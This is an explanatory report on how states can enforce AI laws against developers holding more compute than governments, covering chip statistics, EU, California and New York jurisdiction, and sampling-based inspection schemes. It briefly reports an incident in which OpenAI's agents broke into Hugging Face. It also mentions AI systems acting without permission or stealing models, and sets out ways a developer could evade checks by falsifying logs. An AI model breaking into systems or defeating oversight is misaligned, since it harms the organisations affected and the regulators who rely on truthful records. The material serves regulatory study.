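# Enforcing national AI rules on companies that hold more computing power than any state

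## Who holds the computing power, and what enforcement requires

National AI rules are the laws and orders by which a state governs how companies build, sell and run artificial intelligence. They may require a company to test a model before release, report accidents, keep a product away from children or answer an inspector's questions. Enforcement means finding out whether a company has obeyed and making it obey if it has not, which is usually the job of a regulator backed by the courts. AI adds an unusual difficulty because only a few companies build the most capable models, people in most countries use their products at the same time, and each of these companies can use more computing power than any government appears to own. Whether this prevents governments from enforcing their rules depends on what "more than any government" means and which parts of enforcement require computing power.

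### Who owns the chips

In AI, "compute" means the specialised chips on which companies train and run models, along with the data centres and electricity that support them. Chips differ widely in speed, so analysts measure a stock of them in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (a 2022 model) that would have the same computing power. *AI Chip Owners*, a dataset from the research organisation Epoch AI, calculates this by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's own TPUv7 chip performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The calculation ignores memory, bandwidth and software, so Epoch AI treats the conversions as approximate, and as most accurate for training.

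A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest capability reached so far, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. A hyperscaler is one of the largest data-centre companies. In the US counts below, the hyperscalers are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Google and Meta are both frontier developers and hyperscalers.

At the end of 2025, Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Almost 4 million of these came from its own TPUs, with a confidence interval of 3.1 to 4.5 million. All Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the world total, less than any one of the top American hyperscalers. The five hyperscalers together held 71%, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. These were still the latest figures in Epoch AI's ownership series at the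 end of November 2026.

The total is uncertain. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but some were not yet running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million were in operation if chips take one quarter to go from delivery into service, and about 12 million if they take two. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the yearly survey by Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, gives a figure of 17.1 million. The figure for China's share excludes smuggled chips and any computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI cites an estimate that more than 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips were smuggled in 2024, far fewer than the millions needed to close the gap.

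OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use, so the largest owners of chips are not necessarily the largest users. OpenAI probably used the most at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives a median estimate of 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, though the interval overlaps heavily with Google DeepMind's. The medians for the five largest frontier developers add up to about 6.1 million, probably under half of the chips then running. The rest served cloud customers, smaller developers and uses such as Instagram's recommendation systems.

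Governments once held most AI computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates from its list of large AI clusters that private companies' share rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. Public clusters grew by a factor of 1.8 a year over that period, while private ones grew by a factor of 2.7.

### What the best-equipped government has

The United States is the natural test, since it has both the money and the chip makers. In October 2025 the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* (2025) described Solstice, a system of 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, as the largest AI supercomputer in the department's laboratories. To compare it with Google's stock one needs a rate of exchange, and rows in Epoch AI's list of clusters supply two:

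- 300,000 chips of the B200 type count as 680,000 H100-equivalents, or 2.27 each.
- 150,000 chips of the GB200 type count as 380,000, or 2.53 each.

Both types belong to the Blackwell generation, so 100,000 Blackwell chips equal 227,000 to 253,000 H100-equivalents. That is about a twentieth of the computing power Google owned at the end of 2025 and about a seventh of what OpenAI used.

The plan may have grown since. According to gentic.news, a news-summary site and so a weak source, by May 2026 Solstice was to have 100,000 chips of Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, with a rating of 5,000 exaflops (an exaflop is a billion billion operations per second). That rating is consistent with NVIDIA (2026), which claims more than 7 exaflops for a rack of 144 of the new chips, or about 49 petaflops each. At the 2 petaflops per H100 that Epoch's list implies, 5,000 exaflops would equal 2.5 million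 H100-equivalents, half of Google's stock. This is an upper bound because H100-equivalents are based on 8-bit arithmetic. If the rating refers to 4-bit arithmetic, as Nvidia's headline figures for AI often do, the 8-bit figure would be at most half as large.

Solstice also does not exist yet. The June 2026 version of Argonne National Laboratory's *Next-Generation AI Systems* lists both Solstice and its smaller companion, Equinox, as still being planned. In July the laboratory asked industry how to build, run and pay for a national centre with 100,000 chips, apparently the same project or its successor. It wants mostly private money, at least $6 billion in the first 18 months (Washington Technology, *Argonne National Laboratory seeks help, resources for AI supercomputing center*, 2026). Outside organisations could co-fund the centre or reserve part of its capacity (Smith, *Argonne Seeks Industry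 Input on National AI Supercomputing Center*, 2026). A machine built on these terms would stand on government land, but the contracts would determine how much of it the government could direct.

The capacity already running is much smaller. TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* reports that Lux, the first machine in the department's AI-for-science programme to enter service, opened to scientific users in November 2026 with a little over 4,000 AMD chips. Its peak of 20 exaflops at 8 bits is equivalent to about 10,000 H100s. Half of its computing time is for sale.

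| Holder or machine | H100-equivalents | Basis | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | about 5,000,000 | owned, end of 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Meta | 2,300,000 | owned, end of 2025 | Epoch AI |
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | used, end of 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | used, end of 2025 | Epoch AI |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | used, end of 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Solstice, as first announced | 227,000–253,000 | planned | arithmetic from Department of Energy |
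| Lux | about 10,000 | running, November 2026 | arithmetic from TechRadar |

The comparison makes the government side look stronger than it is, because it sets a machine planned for some future year against the computing power companies held at the end of 2025. The world's total computing power roughly tripled during that year.

### Three readings of "more compute than any state"

A company might hold more computing power than a state owns, more than is located on the state's territory, or more than the state could lawfully commandeer. People who say that companies hold more computing power than states rarely specify which of these they mean, and the three comparisons give different results.

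As far as public evidence shows, the largest companies own more computing power than any state, and secret purchases could not change this by much. The five hyperscalers and the Chinese companies account for about 76% of the chips sold. The other 24% or so is spread among SpaceXAI, smaller cloud companies, universities and every government, so a single government that had secretly bought all of it would only match Google. China's figure counts chips held by companies, which the state may or may not control. If the Chinese state owned all of them, it would have had about 1.16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to chipbriefing in *Weekly*, which apparently took the number from the New York Times. Google has more than four times as many.

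On territory the claim fails for the United States. Epoch AI does not record where the chips in its ownership data stand, and American hyperscalers often build abroad, so the exact American share is uncertain. But for Google to hold more than everything on US soil, over three quarters of the world's chips would have to stand somewhere else. The record of individual sites makes that very hard to believe. Each data centre that Epoch AI lists as the largest in the world at some point since August 2024 is in the United States. Huawei's big site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, by the estimate in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. (Add the five hyperscalers together and the comparison gets closer, since part of their 71% is abroad. But an authority enforces a rule against one company at a time.)

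For most other states the territorial claim is true, and planned construction will not change that soon. The largest French project in Epoch AI's list would add about 1.3 million H100-equivalents in 2028, and the largest Indian one about 1.1 million in 2027, each around a quarter of what Google already had in 2025. The United Arab Emirates could become an exception. A five-gigawatt campus planned for Abu Dhabi by 2030 might hold 20 million H100-equivalents, as many as chip makers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025. This is a very rough guess based on the site's power supply, and Google's stock will also grow in the meantime.

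The third reading counts the computing power a state could legally commandeer. That includes what its officials can physically reach and whatever a company under its orders will hand over from abroad. Google is an American company with much of its hardware at home. If US law lets the government take control of such a company's data centres, or merely put its own work first in the queue, then Google cannot hold more than the government could commandeer, because Google's own hardware is part of that total. The Defense Production Act of 1950 already lets the president give priority to work needed for national defence. So the claim is probably false of the United States on this reading too, although this is an inference from the statute rather than a court's ruling. Other states could commandeer less. A French requisition order applies in France, but nobody in Tennessee has to carry it out. China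 has wide powers over companies on its soil, but there are too few chips there to make up the difference.

Most states, then, are outmatched on all three counts, and the United States on ownership alone.

### Home, host and supplier states

That difference comes from where the companies are based and where their machines are located. A developer's home state is where it has its legal seat, leadership and main assets, which for OpenAI is the United States. A host state is any other state whose residents use the developer's models, such as France for OpenAI. A supplier state controls something the developer needs, such as chips, chipmaking machines, power or land. The Emirates are becoming a supplier state for OpenAI because the Abu Dhabi campus is to include a one-gigawatt data centre for the company.

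Each term describes a state's relation to a particular company, so one state can fall under several terms. France is a host state to OpenAI and the home state of Mistral, a French developer. The United States is the home state of every company in the table above and a supplier state to Chinese developers, with some power to withhold supplies. When it tightened export controls on the H20, a chip Nvidia had made for the Chinese market, official Nvidia exports to China paused. Epoch AI notes that Huawei then overtook Nvidia as China's leading source of AI computing power, at least by rated speed. A supplier state's refusal can hurt a customer, but it also gives the customer a reason to find another supplier.

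### What an authority needs, and where compute comes in

Suppose a host state obliges every AI company that serves its residents to report serious accidents, and a foreign developer keeps quiet about one. To make the rule bind, the authority needs five things:

1. A legal basis: a statute that covers a company with no office in the country and names the authority as the body to apply it.
2. Knowledge of the facts, here that the accident happened and that the developer knew.
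3. An order, meaning a decision addressed to this company that tells it what to do and by when.
4. A sanction, which is the cost of disobeying, such as a fine or the loss of the market.
5. A way to compel, for the case where the company neither obeys nor pays. This could be a bank account, a local subsidiary, a supplier who will cut the company off, or another state's court.

A state can establish the legal basis and issue the order without any computing power of its own. Compute matters for these steps only as a measure. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk, which brings extra duties, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP (one FLOP is one arithmetic operation).

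Enforcement requires knowing the facts, and this is the requirement that the imbalance in computing power affects most directly. Epoch AI estimates that a laboratory with a million H100-equivalents could carry out dozens of training runs at once on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. That implies each run would use some tens of thousands of H100-equivalents, several times the whole of Lux. No inspector can repeat a developer's experiments at that rate, or even a decent sample of them, but inspectors seldom have to. They can use logs, messages and witnesses to establish whether a company hid an accident, and an authority can put test questions to a model on the developer's own chips if the law requires the developer to allow it.

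A state needs no computing power to fine a company, but if it shuts out a model, it must do without it or run a substitute, which requires chips. OpenAI used roughly half of its compute in 2025 to serve about a billion users, which comes to fewer than 900 H100-equivalents per million users. At that rate, a country with 20 million users would need about 17,000, more than Lux has but far fewer than Solstice would have. The estimate is crude, and people who give long tasks to AI agents (systems that work through many steps with software tools and little human approval) use far more computing power than people who ask simple questions. Still, a middling state could run a national substitute if it had a model it was allowed to use, though training a rival to the best models would be much harder.

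A state's ability to compel a company depends more on where the company's chips are than on how many it has. A data centre is hard to hide and slow to move. OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 was 1.9 gigawatts, enough for about 1.5 million American homes, and a load of that size needs land, permits and a grid connection from the state where it is located. That state can act against the company's compute as property within its territory, and more compute there gives it more leverage. Compute would help a company resist only if the company, or an AI system acting without permission, used it to attack the state's own networks. A state that hosts none of the developer's machines lacks this leverage, however powerful its own supercomputers are. It must act through the money its residents pay, the company's local staff and customers, or the help of a state that does host the machines.

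## Finding a legal basis: which state can reach which activity

A foreign developer that receives an order can first object that the state's law does not apply to it. International law gives states wide freedom to make rules about people and events abroad, provided they have a real link to what they regulate. It gives them far less freedom to act there. Inspectors may enter premises or seize property in another country only if that country consents. Lawyers call the first power jurisdiction to prescribe and the second jurisdiction to enforce. A legal basis requires only the first, so a state's law can validly apply to a company that the state has no means of compelling.

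### Six links between a developer and a state

The state where a company is incorporated has the widest claim to regulate it. That state can regulate whatever the company does anywhere, including work the company never sells. A developer could reincorporate in another country, but this achieves little if its directors, researchers and data centres stay behind, because the old home state can still enforce its rules on the company through them.

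A state can claim jurisdiction over a data centre on its territory and over the work done inside it. But the developer can move that work by copying a model's weights (the trained parameters) across a border in hours and running the model at another site. If the developer rents its chips, the state may also find it easier to regulate the company that rents them out than the developer.

Most host states base their jurisdiction on sales or offers to their residents. This is the easiest link for a developer to break, because it can block a country's users and stop taking their payments within a day, though it loses the revenue.

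Jurisdiction based on harm to residents is much harder for a developer to escape by restructuring, because the developer does not choose where an accident does damage. Since 1945, American courts have applied competition law to foreign cartels on the basis of effects inside the United States, and a state could treat an AI accident in the same way. But the claim usually arises only after the harm, and governments disagree about how direct the effect must be.

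States can also regulate their own nationals abroad. In October 2022 the United States barred its citizens and permanent residents from supporting advanced chip production in China without a licence, wherever they worked. A similar rule could stop researchers from working for a foreign AI developer. But the company could replace them, and few states have enough nationals in such jobs for the rule to have much effect.

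A state whose technology is used to make a developer's chips can also claim jurisdiction through its export controls. The developer can avoid those controls only by finding chips made without that technology.

These links overlap, and no general rule gives one state's claim priority over another's. A statute's reach therefore depends largely on which link the legislature writes into it.

### How the EU AI Act reaches foreign developers

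Article 2 of the European Union's *EU AI Act* (2024) covers providers that place general-purpose AI models on the Union market, wherever they are established. A provider is, roughly, the company that develops a model and markets it under its own name. Placing a model on the market means supplying it in the Union for the first time, for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. A company with no office, server or employee in Europe therefore comes under the Act when it opens a free chatbot to Europeans. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, but the clause on foreign providers is unchanged in the current version of *Article 2*.

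The *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out how the European Commission, the EU's executive, interprets being on the Union market. Offering a model through a download, cloud service, phone app or application programming interface (which lets other companies' software call the model) counts. If a developer supplies a model to a customer outside the Union, and the customer builds it into a product sold in Europe, the Commission also considers the model to be on the Union market and the developer to be its provider.

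The developer can avoid this by excluding the Union "in a clear and unequivocal way" from the model's distribution and use. The customer who brings the product to the Union then becomes the provider. This formally closes a loophole, but it may leave the provider's duties with a company that knows little about how the model was trained.

Article 54 gives the authority someone in Europe to write to. Before placing a model on the market, a provider from outside the Union must appoint an authorised representative established there. The representative must:

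- check that the provider has drawn up the required technical documents and met its other duties;
- keep the documents available to the authorities for ten years after the model reaches the market;
- supply information and cooperate when the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these models, makes a reasoned request.

The mandate must let authorities address the representative as well as, or instead of, the provider. If the representative has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. The resignation gives the authority a modest warning but also removes its local contact just when a dispute begins. Article 54 does not require the representative to hold any of the provider's money. Developers of open-source models need no representative unless the model carries systemic risk.

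The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on AI models since 2 August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*.

### California and New York

New York and California select companies by their size and the scale of their training, whereas the EU's rules apply when a model enters its market. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 according to Pozza, Scott and White (2026), covers companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models using more than 10^26 operations, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come*. California's SB 53 uses the same two thresholds for its heaviest duties.

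New York's law covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that California's law has no such clause, and suggests that New York's wording could help against a challenge under the Dormant Commerce Clause, a constitutional doctrine that limits how far one state may burden trade with the others. The omission probably doesn't invalidate California's law. In a 2023 case about California's pork rules, the US Supreme Court rejected the argument that a state law is almost automatically invalid if it has effects outside the state. OpenAI and Anthropic also have their headquarters in San Francisco, so their link to California is hardly in doubt.

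A developer could try to avoid New York's law by keeping its engineers and machines out of the state. The words "in whole or in part" make that difficult, since a small team working on the model there might be enough for the law to apply. Offering the model to New Yorkers would presumably count as deploying it.

### Models that a company keeps for itself

A rule triggered by sale may not cover a model that its developer uses only internally. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, points out that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, and that a company might never release some models. Researchers commonly assume that a developer's internal models are its most capable. Developers can use these models to design and train their successors, which could speed up AI development while outsiders know little about it.

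Whether the EU Act covers such a model is an open question, but three parts of its text suggest that it does not. Article 2 covers AI *systems* when a provider places them on the market or puts them into service, but it covers general-purpose *models* only when a provider places them on the market. (A system is a model together with the software and tools that let people use it.) The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research before they reach the market. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, says the model duties do not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

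Pistillo, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, replies that engineers usually use a model inside a system, such as a coding agent, rather than on its own. "Putting into service" includes supplying a system for the company's own use in the Union. Under another sentence of recital 97, a model built into its developer's own system counts as placed on the market once that system is put into service. On this reading, the Act covers a model once its developer gives European staff an internal coding agent built on it.

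This argument has some force. But if nearly every internal use involves a system, and every such system puts its model on the market, the recital's exception for internal processes covers almost nothing. The argument also depends on use "in the Union", and Pistillo accepts that this phrase is unclear. A model that runs in Texas for staff in Texas seems to fall outside it. Article 2 separately covers foreign AI systems whose output is used in the Union, so research results sent to a Paris office might qualify. But that clause applies to systems, while the duties to evaluate a model, reduce its systemic risks and report serious incidents fall on providers of models.

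The Commission takes a position between the two. Under its guidelines, a model counts as placed on the market if the company uses it for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the Union. Pistillo cites this example to support a broad reading, but there he quotes only the words about internal processes and omits the conditions. Under the full wording, a model that checks every answer of a public chatbot is probably covered, but one that helps design next year's chatbot may not be. The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

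Even if the Act generally covers internal use, a developer could invoke Article 2(6), which exempts models and systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Pistillo interprets this narrowly by analogy with EU chemicals law, which distinguishes scientific research, done under controlled conditions and in quantities below one tonne a year, from research aimed at developing products. Under this reading, small models trained to study how AI misbehaves would be exempt, but a system that automates work on the company's next commercial model would not. Other authors compare the exemption with EU data protection law, where "scientific research" includes technological development and privately funded work. A court that preferred this comparison could exempt much more.

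The EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide that developers can follow to show compliance, treats the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. Developers who sign it must report how they have used a model in developing other models, and must assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release. If a model eventually goes on sale, the authority can therefore learn about its earlier internal use. But the code does not bring a model that never goes on sale within the Act, and Pistillo treats these as separate questions.

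California's law is much clearer. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53, defines catastrophic risk to include risk from a developer's own development, storage or use of a model. Large developers must assess and manage the risk from internal use, and send summaries of their assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists four main duties, of which only the public report on a new model depends on making the model available to third parties. New York's scope clause can also cover an unreleased model, because a company can develop or operate a model in New York without selling it.

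Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would go further and use a company's total yearly spending on AI research or compute as the trigger for regulation. They give the example of a developer that uses a regulated model to discover a more efficient design, then trains a successor with too little compute to meet the legal threshold. A rule based on spending would cover the developer whatever it did with either model. The spending trigger determines which companies a law covers, but a state would still need one of the six links to apply that law to a foreign company.

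### Data centres in orbit

A developer might try to escape states' territorial power by putting its data centres in orbit. Companies are seriously exploring this, though on a tiny scale so far. Starcloud, an American start-up, launched a satellite carrying a single Nvidia H100 in November 2025. Google plans to test its chips on two prototype satellites by early 2027 under Project Suncatcher. SpaceX applied to the US Federal Communications Commission in January 2026 for permission to operate up to a million data-centre satellites, though that figure is better read as an upper limit than as the number it plans to build.

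Computing in space would still be subject to law. Under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the state that registers a space object "shall retain jurisdiction and control" over it while it is in space. Article VI makes states responsible for the space activities of their private companies and requires them to authorise and continually supervise those activities. If the United States registers a satellite, American law can apply to the chips on board much as it does to chips in Tennessee.

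A developer could look for a more lenient registry, as shipowners do with flags, but only a launching state may register a satellite. A launching state is one that launches the satellite, arranges the launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. If several states qualify, they agree on which one will register it. A subsidiary in a lenient country might arrange the launch and so allow that country to qualify. The parent company would still have a home state, though, and the satellites would need ground stations and radio frequencies, which other states license. Orbit makes physical inspection close to impossible, and it means that no host state has the data centre on its territory.

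### One developer, several claims

Suppose a developer is incorporated in Delaware and has its head office in San Francisco. It owns data centres in the United States, France and the United Arab Emirates. It has users in a hundred countries, and some of its American users live in New York. It meets the size thresholds of both American state laws. Its best model stays in the American data centre, where staff in California use it to design successors.

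| Authority | What it can order for released models | What it can order for the internal model |
|---|---|---|
| US federal government | Whatever Congress has authorised | The same, wherever the model runs |
| California | A safety framework, release reports and incident reports | Risk assessments for internal use, with summaries to the state |
| New York, from 2027 | A safety framework and incident reports | The same, but only if some development or operation takes place in New York |
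| European Union | Technical documents, a representative and, for systemic risk, evaluations and incident reports | Disputed; the claim is stronger if a European service depends on the model |
| France, as site of a data centre | Conditions on the site and its power supply | Nothing through the site unless a copy runs there |
| United Arab Emirates | Conditions on the data centre and on service to residents | Nothing through the site unless a copy runs there |
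| A state with users only | Conditions on service to residents | Remedies for harm to its residents, if its law provides them |

The developer could easily change some of these entries. Running the internal model in France overnight to use spare chips would strengthen the argument that the developer had put a system into service for its own use in the Union. Moving the model to the Emirates would give that state a claim without ending the American one. Even if a subsidiary in Abu Dhabi owned the model, US law could require the American parent to control what the subsidiary did with it.

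A state where a developer has users but no other presence has one further option, which is to make the sale of public models conditional on the developer's conduct elsewhere. For instance, it could require any developer that serves its residents to report on all its internal models. The EU's deforestation regulation similarly makes market access for goods such as cocoa and soy depend on how producers abroad have used their land. The sale gives the state a legal link to the developer, and the condition can then cover models the developer does not sell. A developer that does not want to disclose those models can still leave the market, which would put them beyond the state's reach again.

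## Inspecting a developer that has more compute than the inspector

Once a state's law covers a developer, the authority must check whether the developer complies. The developer holds the logs, employs the engineers and controls far more chips than the inspector. How much this gap in chips matters depends on what the inspector wants to know, because some checks take more resources as the developer grows, while others take about the same for a company of any size.

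### Which checks need chips

An inspector needs lawyers and a few people who understand AI systems to find out from logs, messages and witnesses whether a company hid an accident. That work costs about the same even if the developer doubles its chips the following year. Tips from employees cost even less. Engineers, contractors and compliance staff can report anonymously through the EU AI Office's whistleblower tool and answer follow-up questions in a secure inbox, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*.

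To test for a capability such as breaking into a well-defended network, testers have to let the model try, often for hours at a time and with many combinations of tools and instructions. A cheap test can reveal a dangerous ability but can't rule one out, because a customer who spends more on the same task might succeed. Testing budgets therefore have to grow with the budgets of the people who might misuse the model.

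Rare faults also take a lot of testing to find. If a model does something dangerous once in a million uses, testers need about three million trials for a 95% chance of seeing it. A developer with a billion users who each ask one question a day would encounter the same fault about a thousand times daily. If the developer keeps usable records, the inspector can learn of the fault with much less work by reading them.

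Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI innovation and law programme at the University of Texas School of Law, has warned of a "tokenocracy", in which only people with access to chips and tokens can do the research that holds AI companies to account. Tokens are the units of text that developers use to measure how much a customer uses a model. Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026) reports his main example, the outside inquiry into the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The investigators worked unpaid, without all the relevant files, and relied on $400,000 of credits from OpenAI.

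The example only partly supports Frazier's warning. The investigators needed a legal right to demand the missing files, and more chips would not have produced them. The credits are better evidence, because people often use AI models to read long logs, so even inspecting documents takes some compute. But $400,000 is a small sum for a government. Frazier's warning applies most to universities and charities. It applies to governments mainly when they test what a model can do, and even then a law can make the developer supply the chips.

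### Checking a random sample

Suppose a developer must report its large training runs, and a share *f* of its chips is working on one that it has not reported. An inspector who picks one chip at random and examines its records will miss the breach with probability 1 − *f*. Two independent picks both miss with probability (1 − *f*)², and *n* picks all miss with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one offending chip is therefore:

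P = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

With *f* = 1% and *n* = 300, the chance that every check misses the breach is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049, so the inspector finds it about 95% of the time. The formula does not include the size of the fleet, so 300 checks work about as well on five million chips, roughly Google's stock at the end of 2025, as on ten thousand. (The chance of detection is very slightly higher in the smaller fleet if the inspector never picks the same chip twice, because each compliant chip checked leaves fewer compliant chips to draw from.) The same calculation works if the inspector samples segments of a work log instead of chips.

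A breach involving 1% of a company's chips is larger when the fleet is larger. In a fleet of ten thousand it involves 100 chips, but in a fleet of five million it involves 50,000, enough for a training run on the scale of GPT-4. If a small fraction *f* of the chips is breaking the rules, an inspector needs about 3/*f* random checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. With 25,000 offending chips among five million, that is about 600 checks, which a modest agency could manage. With only 100, it is about 150,000. Sampling is therefore a good way to enforce rules that a company can break only by using a large part of its compute, such as a duty to report frontier training runs, but a poor way to find a small project that is dangerous for some other reason.

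### Re-running part of a training run

The inspector also needs a way to tell from a chip's records what the chip was doing. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), named after a DeepMind language model, proposes one. Each chip's firmware would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights in its memory. The developer would keep a transcript of every training run, including the data, settings and checkpoints (saved copies of the weights), so that it could show which run produced a given snapshot. Governments would track chip sales so that nobody could build up a secret stock.

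Inspectors then choose chips at random, read the snapshots and ask the developer to account for each. To test an answer, they repeat a short stretch of the training between two checkpoints and see whether they arrive at nearly the same weights. Repeating a whole frontier run would be out of the question for most states, but a small part of one is affordable. For a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, five times the threshold in the New York and California laws, the steps are:

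1. One-thousandth (0.1%) of the run is 5 × 10^23 FLOP.
2. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% utilisation it performs 4 × 10^14.
3. A thousand H100s together perform 4 × 10^17 per second.
4. Dividing 5 × 10^23 by 4 × 10^17 gives 1.25 million seconds, or about two weeks.

That is roughly 350,000 chip-hours. It would cost about $1 million at an assumed rent of $3 per chip-hour, and it would occupy a tenth of the US government's Lux machine.

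The inspector can use the sampling formula to plan those two weeks. If the inspector divides the training log into 300,000 equal segments and draws 300 of them, each takes about 70 minutes to repeat on the thousand chips. A developer that had falsified 1% of the log would then have about a 5% chance of escaping detection, provided that a re-run always exposes a false segment. For a run ten times as large, the inspector could still repeat 300 segments of the original size in two weeks and have the same chance of catching a developer that had falsified 1% of the log, whereas repeating 0.1% of the run would take ten times as long.

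Re-runs are not always conclusive, because two computers that repeat the same training step rarely agree to the last digit. Small differences in the order of additions change the rounding. The inspector has to tolerate some mismatch, and a developer can try to hide cheating within that margin. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Dami Choi, Shavit and David Duvenaud, 2023) added a check based on memorisation. A model usually does better on text it has just trained on, so each checkpoint should show traces of the data that the transcript lists immediately before it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Mauricio Baker and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of verification, from security features inside chips to whistleblower programmes, so that a cheating developer would have to defeat several at once. These remain research proposals, and no government is known to have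 applied the full scheme to a commercial developer's fleet.

### How a developer could defeat the checks

An inspector can only draw a sample from a list. If the forbidden work takes place in a data centre that the developer has left off the list, *f* is zero for every chip the inspector might pick, and no number of checks will find the work. The authority has to find the site by other means, such as electricity records, chip sales or an informant. These work well for finding a site that draws a gigawatt, but less well for finding a few thousand chips that the developer rents abroad through another company.

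False logs make each check less likely to expose a breach. If an examination exposes a breach only half the time, 300 checks at *f* = 1% succeed about 78% of the time instead of 95%, and the inspector needs about 600 to get back to 95%. A developer that learns which segments the inspector wants before it hands over the log could also repair those segments. As a precaution, the inspector can make the developer submit a cryptographic fingerprint of the whole log before naming any segments. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters a single entry. It proves that nobody has changed the log since, but the log could have been false from the beginning, so Shavit wants the chips themselves to make the record.

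The most serious obstacle for a host state is that its inspectors have no right to enter sites abroad, so they must rely on the files a developer chooses to send. In July 2026 the EU gained a power of entry under Article 75a of the AI Act, which lets officials enter a company's premises, copy its records, question its staff and seal rooms, with police help if necessary. But the power covers only premises in the Union, and it applies to AI systems within the AI Office's remit, not to models as such. These systems are mainly those that a developer has built on its own model and those that form part of very large online platforms. An inspector could use the power to question staff at a Paris office about a chatbot, but not to visit the San Francisco laboratory where the company trained the underlying model.

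### The EU's first information requests

For models, the AI Office has to start by requesting documents. Article 91 lets the Commission demand the technical documents that a provider must keep and any other information it needs to assess the provider's compliance with the Act. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and mention the fines for false or incomplete answers.

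The Commission first used this power in August 2026, almost certainly on the 24th, the date Mätzler gives in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives 29 August, but Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, so he is closer to the events. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* also reported on 26 August that the Commission had used its powers that week. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, published over the weekend of 29 and 30 August (inferred from The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026).

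Accounts also differ on whether the companies had to reply. The requests to model providers were legally binding, even though the letters were titled "Simple request for information". Article 91, which applies to models, has no voluntary category and obliges the provider to supply what the Commission asks for. Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply, of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 75a defines a simple request as one that a company may ignore, so long as any answer it gives is correct, but that definition applies to AI systems rather than models. Euractiv reports that the Commission would send a second request before fining a company for not replying, so companies seem to have some leeway in practice.

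The questions fell into two sets. Developers of some of the most advanced models had to explain how they stop people or an AI from stealing the model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor a model's use after release. More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules. According to Mondaq, these companies had neither published the required summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. The groups may overlap, because Mätzler describes extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk. MLex reported that the recipients were in the United States, Europe and Asia.

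The Commission does not need to own any chips to ask these questions. Asking them also fits the preference it states in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, which is to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and use formal powers only where talks fall short. Virkkunen told Euractiv that some providers received no request because the Commission was already in close contact with them.

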